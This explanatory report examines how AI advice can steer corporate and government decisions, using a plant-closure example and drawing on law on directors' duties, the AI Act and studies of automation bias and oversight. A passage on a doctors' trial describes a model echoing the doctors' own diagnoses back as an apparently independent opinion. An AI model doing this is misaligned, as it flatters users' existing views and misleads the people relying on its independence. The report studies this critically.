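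The list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The employment category covers systems for choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss. A listed system is exempt from the duties if it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. SCHUFA had described its scores in much the same way. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a credit agency could not use it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

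Most board decisions are not on the list of high-risk uses. A company can ask a chatbot whether to enter a market, buy a competitor or close a plant without any duty under Article 14 or 26. If a manager asked the same chatbot which of plant A's workers to dismiss, that use would be high-risk, and the company might also take on the provider's duties because it had given a general-purpose product a new purpose.

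Those duties are not yet in force. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

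Older law protects plant A's workers more than the AI Act does. A 1998 EU directive requires an employer planning mass redundancies to consult the workers' representatives, give them all relevant information and state its reasons in writing. The representatives could argue that the relevant information includes the spreadsheet and both of the model's memos.

### Directors who rely on advisers

Shareholders can sue directors who decide carelessly, but no board could function if its members had to check every figure themselves. Many large American companies choose Delaware as their legal home, and section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe that the matter is within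 that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company selected the person with reasonable care. This lets boards rely on consultants and on banks that write fairness opinions.

Several lawyers doubt that a model can be such an adviser. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, argues that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or bear legal responsibility, so directors must rely on the people who use and check it. The National Law Review notes that California's equivalent provision also covers only specified kinds of people. The scholars Locke and Bird have suggested that such provisions could become too narrow and may need amending as more advice comes from machines without human help.

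The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a model's advice usually reaches a board through an employee. If the packaging company were a Delaware corporation, a slide reading "Finance proposes closing A" would be an employee's report, which section 141(e) plainly covers. If the slide read "The AI recommends A", someone could argue that the directors had not relied on anyone the section covers. A court might still treat the slide as a report from the finance director who presented it, but a manager who credits a model to avoid blame could leave the board with weaker legal protection than an ordinary signed proposal would.

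A 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that Delaware protects directors' informed reliance on competent experts but not "blind reliance". On this view, courts would ask whether the directors had made a sustained effort to understand the algorithm's role in how the company monitors risk, and whether anyone had validated and reviewed the algorithm, but would not judge its quality. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, describes a higher standard: a board may get help in preparing a decision, but the law expects the final judgement, whether careful or intuitive, to be the members' own. Langenbucher asks what remains of that judgement when a model devises the strategies, evaluates them and suggests the best one.

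In one account, *Ownership and Trust* (2025) explains that because board members must fully own their decisions, judges trust them and do not second-guess their honest, informed choices.

 This protection is called the business judgment rule.

In *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could invoke Australia's business judgment rule. The rule requires directors to consciously make a judgement and rationally believe that it serves the company. An earlier Australian judge explained that a rational belief does not need convincing reasons, but does need some arguable reasoning behind it. A director with no such reasoning would therefore fail the test, though one with a thin reason, such as "unit cost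 matters most and A costs more", might pass.

Australia's provision on reliance also demands more than Delaware's text does. Bell reads it as covering only advice from people, and it requires a director to make an "independent assessment" of that advice. He asks how anyone could assess advice when neither the underlying data nor the model's reasoning can be known. That is a serious problem when the model gives only a recommendation, but less so when the recommendation comes with figures. The packaging company's directors could have asked the accountants what the unit costs included without knowing how the model worked.

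Bell was giving a lecture rather than deciding a case, and he left many questions open. He cites Professor O'Malley's argument that directors may one day have to use AI to be well enough informed for the rule to protect them. If so, directors who don't consult a model might run as much risk as those who simply do what it recommends.

A more immediate danger is that a court can learn from a manager's prompts what the manager wanted before the model gave its advice. Bell describes a Delaware case in which this happened. The South Korean game publisher Krafton had bought a studio, Unknown Worlds, and agreed to pay a further $250 million if the studio's games earned enough. When a new game looked likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive asked the company's lawyers for a way out, and they warned him that dismissing key staff would not remove the obligation. He then asked ChatGPT,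 followed almost all of its recommendations and later deleted the chats. The court found that Krafton had broken the agreement, and the ChatGPT material became evidence against him. The case concerned a contract, so it did not test directors' duties.

*Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes board decisions about adopting AI as "pretty watertight" against claims that they were not in the company's best interests.

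That 2026 paper adds that shareholders first have to gain access to the courts, where judges are reluctant to make business decisions themselves. Since 1986, Delaware has also let companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions. A director who loses the protection of the business judgment rule has not necessarily broken any duty, because someone still has to prove carelessness.

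In March 2026, an Australian court ruled on a case that the regulator had brought against directors and officers of the casino company Star. Justice Michael Lee used the judgment to comment on AI in boardrooms. He held that a director's duty of care is personal and requires "informed human judgment", the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) reports. According to *AI governance*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, he did not object to AI assistance but warned that it must not become an excuse. The regulator nevertheless failed to prove its case against Star's non-executive directors, even though the judge did not think the board had pressed managers with difficult questions.

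The Italian professors Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that although the AI Act does not regulate boards directly, its expectations of oversight and traceability will change how courts assess directors' judgement. Board Agenda's *Directors should be liable for AI boardroom use* (2026) reports their proposal to protect only directors who question AI tools critically, demand traceability and document why they relied on them. A board that spent its twenty minutes on severance terms and the press, instead of questioning the AI's recommendation, would not be protected. Documents alone would prove little, because a board could have a chatbot write its reasons. Minutes that record a director's question and the answer would be better evidence.

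### Public bodies and the duty to give reasons

Governments usually owe the public an explanation that companies do not. In the EU, the right to good administration requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Agencies must not ignore an important aspect of the problem or rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. Courts also guard against pretext, where the stated reason is not the real one. Of the rules in this section, the one against pretext comes closest to a direct ban on using a model as cover.

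In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Arvind Salem argues that agencies using AI cannot be sure of meeting these standards. A regulator that uses a model to evaluate a drug cannot tell which factors affect the output, or how much. If the output reflects racist claims from social media, an agency that follows it may be relying on race without knowing it. Salem cites an algorithm in Arkansas that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

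Courts cannot see into officials' minds either, so they check the procedures that officials followed. Salem thinks this compromise suits AI less well, because agencies have to use people but don't have to use AI, and because officials swear oaths and have whistleblower protection. The argument is strongest for systems bought from vendors who keep the training data secret. But it understates what an agency can learn by rerunning a model with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an official who has already decided the case.

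In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. He opposes making courts rely on explanations of AI outputs, because an agency could give a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the result. He proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each consequential system. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results and changes, the officials responsible for it, and whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. If an agency's audits met set standards, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, but challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

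An agency could pass such an audit and still hide a political choice, which is the problem of value laundering. Caputo therefore suggests that AI tools could help legislators by stating the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion and showing how it would change under others. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and brings benefits worth $200 million in 30 years. If officials discount future benefits by 2% a year, those benefits are worth about $110 million today, which is more than the rule costs. At 3% they are worth about $82 million, which is less. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much to care about people in the future, and an agency that reported only that "the analysis does not support the rule" would conceal that judgement.

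Caputo proposes random audits of officials' responses to find out whether they are reviewing recommendations or only signing them. An official who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrules the system, is probably not exercising judgement. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would have to write out their reasons for agreeing. No court has adopted these proposals as a general standard.

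The audits would make it much harder to pass off a signature as a review, but a low override rate is ambiguous. If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100, an official who overrules it once in 100 cases may be doing the job perfectly or may have picked a case at random. Auditors would have to check whether the official overruled the system in the one case it got wrong.

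## Internal rules that keep models from choosing

The law on automated decisions rarely covers a choice such as which of two plants to close, so a company that wants its directors to make that choice must write its own rules. It first has to decide which tasks to give the model, since "using AI for advice" could mean anything from looking up lease terms to naming the plant.

### From gathering facts to selecting

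The table lists seven tasks. Each leaves people less to decide than the one above it.

| Task | What a model would do for the packaging company | What it could settle without anyone noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Look up unit costs, lease terms and orders | Which facts count as relevant |
| List options | Suggest closing A, closing B, selling one plant or shortening shifts | Which alternatives the directors consider |
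| Argue for each option | Write the best case for every alternative | Which reasons sound strongest |
| Score | Mark each option on cost, delivery risk and effect on staff | How bad a lost job or a late delivery is |
| Rank | Put the options in order | How much each criterion counts |
| Recommend | Name one option and defend it | Which option the directors have to argue against |
| Select | Choose the plant, leaving the board only to approve | The decision itself |

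Scores and rankings already favour one option, so they are recommendations too. "Recommend" in the table means naming a single favourite outright.

*Who Does What?* (2026) classifies the roles that people give language models in decisions. It distinguishes roles in which a model makes an explicit prediction, because an organisation can feed predictions into an automated process that bypasses human deliberation. A "decision scaffolder", a model that helps people work through a question in stages, may make them think more actively, but a mistake in an early stage can carry through to the end.

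### Why scoring already chooses

Suppose the packaging company lets its model score the options but not recommend one. The model scores each plant out of ten on three criteria, and a higher score means a stronger case for closure. Plant A scores low for effect on staff because its town depends on the plant. The finance and operations teams propose different weights for the criteria.

| Criterion | Case for closing A | Case for closing B | Finance's weights | Operations' weights |
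|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Delivery risk | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Effect on staff | 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Whoever sets the weights decides which plant closes. With finance's weights, the case for closing A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4 and the case for closing B scores 6.0, so A closes. With operations' weights, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.5, so B closes, although the facts and marks are the same. If delivery risk and effect on staff share the remaining weight equally, A closes whenever cost counts for more than about 54% of the total.

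Leaving out a criterion gives it a weight of zero. The analyst's original prompt left out redundancy pay and the town. If effect on staff has no weight and cost still has three times the weight of delivery risk, A scores 7.25 and B scores 5.5. Leaving out the effect on staff makes the result look more decisive.

The marks also depend on choices. The model's 8 and 5 for cost came from a spreadsheet that included head-office overhead. Without the overhead, the plants cost almost the same to run, so both cases might score 6 on cost. Finance's own weights would then give A 5.2 and B 6.6.

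If a company lets a model score only what it can measure, such as cost, and leaves the rest to the directors, the score may still influence their decision by making them give the scored criterion more weight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green says people do this without realising it.

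### Where organisations draw the line

JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews but bars them from using AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotion, Carrier Management (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) advises companies to include human oversight when they use AI for reviews, to reduce the chance of a discrimination lawsuit.

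A chatbot can still influence the score if its text makes an average year sound excellent and the manager then chooses a score to match. UNC Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026) tells the university's managers not to let AI inflate or embellish performance, and not to "rely on" it to determine ratings. The rule on ratings is weaker than JPMorgan's ban, because a manager who asks a chatbot for a rating and agrees with it can deny having relied on it.

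Research funders are stricter. The NIH, the American government's medical research agency, prohibits peer reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques of grant applications (NIH, 2026). UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, bars assessors from using it to assess applications (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*). Australia's medical research council, the NHMRC, is slightly more permissive. Its *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) allows reviewers to improve the wording of their comments with AI, but they must use their own expertise to evaluate and score applications.

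The organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, used AI to review papers but did not let it give scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and listed strengths and weaknesses. In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents found them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones for spotting technical errors, but also thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. If they are right, AI reviews are more useful for listing problems than for deciding how much they matter.

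Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. The actual influence may have been larger, since people often don't notice what has swayed them.

Boards have vaguer rules. The Australian telecoms company Telstra built an AI agent this year to help its directors find and connect information, and designed it not to tell them how to think, according to Bolton's *Using AI on board papers* (2026). Directors had to complete training before they could use it. *AI use by directors and boards* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), lists relying on an AI summary of unread board papers as a red flag. A summary could have left out the condition about plant B's lease, as the slide did, even though summarising looks like gathering facts. The New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom*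 treats AI as a governance tool rather than a decision-maker, which leaves open whether the tool may rank the options.

Governments also use wording that is hard to test. The UK government's *PPN 017*, a note for officials who buy goods and services, asks them to make decisions with the support of AI systems and not in reliance on them. Local Government Lawyer gives a more practical reason to keep models from scoring bids, which is that public buyers have to give reasons for every score. Canada's Federal Court has gone further, saying it will not use AI to make judgments without first consulting the public, according to The Decision Lab's *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability*.

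Companies that sell AI mostly restrict only the final step of a decision. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Under its national security principles, it also refuses to support high-stakes decisions, including those about the use of force, without appropriate human judgement and accountability. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements, such as human oversight and disclosure of AI use, for high-risk uses, which include legal, financial and employment matters. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that these requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, not when businesses deal with each other. An internal memo about plant closures would seem to fall outside them.

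Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) says that a person must make the final decision when it has legal or similarly significant effects, and must consider factors beyond the software's recommendation. A customer who ignores this commits a serious breach of contract. The rule also protects Salesforce, and The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers* presented it as a statement that the company's AI is not to blame.

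The most demanding of these documents does not sort uses by task at all. Helming and Marsh, in their guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, ask officials and politicians whether a chatbot could affect any of the following:

- the goal
- whose interests matter most
- the account of causes and effects
- the options and trade-offs
- the justification for a recommendation

Copying data from documents into a table usually passes this test, but listing options does not. Uses that could affect these things are still allowed, but each needs an owner who keeps a record and someone else to check it.

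### Settling the weights and a first view in advance

If people set the criteria and weights before anyone sees a score, nobody can adjust the weights to make a favoured option win, and the model cannot supply its own weights unnoticed. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, warned that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as AI requires, and that software will not fall back on common sense when an objective is missing. Current chatbots, by contrast, usually fill in plausible weights when given a vague goal, so the manager may never learn that anything was missing. This is how the packaging company's unit-cost weighting arose.

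UKRI announced that it would trial weighted criteria from October 2026 to balance research quality against the aims of each funding scheme. Even if the weights are fixed early, someone who knows the plants well can still guess which weights will close plant A. The company could reduce that risk by showing the board the 54% break-even point along with the result, so that directors can see how much the result depends on the weight given to cost.

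Directors can also write down their own view before they see the model's output, to limit anchoring, the pull of the first figure or answer that a person sees. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people made estimates and saw an anchoring figure either before or after the relevant information. Each estimate scored 0 if it repeated the anchor and 1 if it was as far from the anchor as the true value was. People who saw the anchor first averaged 0.51, and those who saw it afterwards averaged 0.68.

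"Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt people's automatic acceptance of advice. Gajos and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who had to ask for the AI's suggestion, wait for it or make their own decision first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, and on average they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people who faced these measures also followed correct suggestions less often, which left them with no significant advantage over people who had no AI.

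The measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so an analyst with a deadline would have good reason to skip them.

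Experts who make their own estimate first may still end up close to the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who had already made an estimate moved about halfway towards the software's figure on average, whether or not the move improved their estimate. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

A written first view is still useful because it lets others see how far a person's opinion moved. If the packaging company's finance director had written "close A" before the analyst opened the chatbot, nobody could have presented the model as the source of the idea. If the director had written "close B" and then changed sides, the board could have asked what in the memo changed the director's mind. The record does more to help honest people than to catch dishonest ones, because a director who wanted cover could write something neutral.

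Users also have to keep their own first view out of the prompt. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult the model from the start. The other worked alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the model for a second opinion. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

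In a sample of 58 cases, researchers checked whether all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list. The model had seen the doctor's answers in half of the cases. All three diagnoses appeared in 48% of those cases and in 3% of the others. A director who types a preference into the chat may therefore get it back as an apparently independent opinion.

Working alone first did not make the doctors more accurate either. Those who consulted the model from the start averaged 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the model scored about nine points higher. Both groups scored higher than doctors using ordinary reference sources, who scored 75%. The model alone averaged 87%.

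A system that makes people think first may not teach them more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims, some with an AI that gave its answer first and others with one that presented the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and may have done slightly worse. But the AI's answers during practice were always correct, so the experiment could not show which method made people better at catching errors.

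### Arguing for every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that decision-support systems should stop making recommendations and instead give evidence for and against each possibility. This approach, called evaluative AI, is meant to replace "recommend and defend", the term *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses for systems that give an answer and explain why it is right. A user who sees only that explanation has to accept the answer or look for objections without help.

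The same paper describes how evaluative AI would help diagnose a skin condition. The system rules out unlikely diagnoses, presents several plausible ones, including melanoma, a skin cancer, and sets out the evidence for and against each. A doctor then makes the diagnosis.

Evaluative AI still rests more on argument than on evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formal method for having several models debate competing possibilities, but presented it as a long-term research agenda.

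A model told to argue equally for every option should not make every case equally strong. If the packaging company asked for 300 words in favour of each option, a language model would probably write 300 fluent words for a hopeless one. A better rule would have the model answer the same questions about every option, including what would have to be true for that option to fail. Answering that question could have reminded the board of the condition about plant B's lease.

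Helming and Marsh suggest other checks. Officials can repeat a prompt with a different stated concern to see whether the recommendation changes, or ask a chatbot to criticise a shortlist from the point of view of small business owners and then of commuters. They can also remove the name of an argument's source to see whether the model rates the argument differently.

### Logs, disclosure and written reasons

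The packaging company's analyst discarded a cautious memo and kept a confident one. Logging prompts, outputs and model versions is meant to address this kind of selective rerunning. The version matters because a later model may answer the same prompt differently. The AAAI-26 organisers saved logs and drafts from every stage of the AI reviews. Helming and Marsh want a checker to see at least the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes before approving a document, and to send it back if they are missing. Writing for the World Economic Forum, Bader says companies should also record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, and who approved the result.

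Logs only cover the tools that the organisation controls. The Australian lawyer Valeska Bloch told Bolton that the most common mistake she sees directors make with AI is "shadow use", where people put board papers into unauthorised AI tools. If a manager tests ten versions of a question on a personal phone and then runs the best one at work, the log will show only that version.

Disclosing the use of AI addresses a different failure, in which the people who approve a decision don't know that a model influenced it. But the slide that read "The AI recommends A" had already disclosed that a model was used. A useful disclosure would also describe what people did, for example: "Finance proposes closing A. A model compared the plants using finance's cost figures and its own weights. Its first draft asked for more data."

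People may avoid disclosure because colleagues judge them for it. Nicholas Davis, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told Bolton that when some directors admit to using AI, others at the table become judgemental, and the directors begin to regret speaking up. A rule requiring everyone to say whether and how they used AI would single out fewer people. AICD advises boards to include their own AI use, and management's, in the organisation's AI register.

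A named person then has to write the reasons for the decision. This is meant to prevent cases like the one where the directors could produce a memo but could not say why unit cost outweighed everything else. Helming and Marsh require a single owner who can explain and defend how the chatbot influenced the work, because several reviewers may each assume that another will catch the problems. The Decision Lab cites research showing that people tend to reason more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. Someone who learns of the duty only after the vote can just look for a justification.

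UNC Charlotte tells managers not to paste in AI-generated text without reviewing it, but a reader can't easily tell whether a manager has reviewed it. A director should therefore also question the owner at the meeting, without the document.

### Counting overrides

An organisation that makes the same kind of decision many times can count how often each person rejects the model's recommendation, which may expose people who approve recommendations without judging them. This doesn't work for a one-off decision, such as closing a plant. The Decision Lab suggests that people who overrule a system should choose a short reason, such as "missing context", so that repeated problems reach the team that runs it. Its example is a benefits office where the software keeps flagging applicants with incomplete paperwork as possible fraudsters, although the real causes are language barriers and unstable housing.

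Counting overrides also assumes that people overrule systems for good reasons, and Green argues that they usually do not. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He then compared each approach with research on how people behave. Officials could avoid the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approved everything. People with real discretion tended to overrule algorithms in ways that made outcomes worse, as most of the judges in Angelova's study did. Others trusted the software too much. Police in London believed three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches as were correct.

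Green's review found that "meaningful" oversight worked little better. Explanations did not help people spot errors, and automation bias persisted after training. He also objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. He argues that if an algorithm is so poor that staff must regularly overrule it, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

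Green's survey dates from 2021, so his evidence comes from predictive software, not chatbots. He did not conclude that organisations should abandon oversight, and he considered cognitive forcing promising, though newer studies only partly support that hope. He would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

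Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a model's failures after repeated use. The packaging company could test its staff by putting a known error, such as a misallocated overhead, into a few practice memos and seeing who finds it.

### Steering without a recommendation

A model can influence a choice without scoring, ranking or recommending anything. The skin-diagnosis system in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, but first removes the conditions it classifies as unlikely. If one of those is the right answer, a balanced account of the others will not help the doctor find it. Similarly, an even comparison of plants A and B would leave out the option of keeping both open on shorter shifts.

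The order of the options also seems to matter. Models favoured the first-listed option in the experiment, and the anchoring research suggests that order affects people too. A company can shuffle the options and give directors different versions, but this doesn't make up for options missing from the list.

Helming and Marsh offer a partial remedy in an invented scene at a transport ministry. An official lists the stakeholders, their interests and the likely trade-offs before opening a chatbot, and marks everything added afterwards. Her manager then asks outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist. In a later review, the team notices that chatbots had mentioned retailers and disability groups only when someone asked about them. The packaging company could likewise have asked people at both plants for alternatives before the analyst wrote a prompt. Asking them would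 also have revealed who had removed the other options, if anyone remembered.

### What a ban on selection costs

Keeping a model from choosing can make decisions worse when the model would choose better than the people using it. In Everett's trial, neither group of doctors did better than the model working alone. A hospital that barred the model from offering a diagnosis, to protect its doctors' independence, might leave its patients worse off. However, the trial used written cases, so the doctors did not have to question or examine patients, and the model's advantage may be smaller on a ward.

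The evidence from peer review is more mixed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores from human and AI-written reviews with the final decisions at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, which would be 50% if the scores were random. Across 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-written review, the figure was 82% for human scores, 71% for AI scores and 88% for all scores combined.

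That doesn't necessarily mean that removing the AI scores would lose information. The people who made the final decisions had presumably read both kinds of review, so the scores may have predicted those decisions partly by influencing them. Averaging more reviews also reduces random variation, whoever wrote them. The comparison shows which scores matched the conference's decisions, not which papers deserved to get in.

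UKRI is looking for better evidence before it relaxes its ban. It plans a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with its panels' decisions. The trial should show where a model and a panel disagree without affecting anyone's grant, but not which was right, because UKRI won't know what the rejected projects would have achieved.

Nobody can check afterwards whether closing a plant was the right decision, so barring the model from choosing reduces measurable accuracy very little. A ban on consulting it at all could do more harm, since it might have spotted the overhead.

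### Paperwork as cover

An organisation can follow all these rules and still launder a decision. It could set weights that suit the finance director, record a neutral first view, log a clean set of prompts and file a statement of reasons that a chatbot drafted. It would then have more documentation to show anyone who later questioned the closure.

Green found that in government, too, human oversight gave people a false sense of security and shifted blame to junior staff. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of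 the time. He and the companies had chosen to use it, and the rule that a person must check each match made it easier for them to blame the officers.

More forms would not fix this, because the people who design a procedure also decide what it leaves out. Outsiders can test the procedure by asking for something it did not produce. For example, the workers at plant A could ask what would have happened if cost had counted for half the score. A company whose directors had really weighed the question could answer quickly. With the other two criteria sharing the rest equally, A gets 6.0 and B gets 6.25, so plant B would close.
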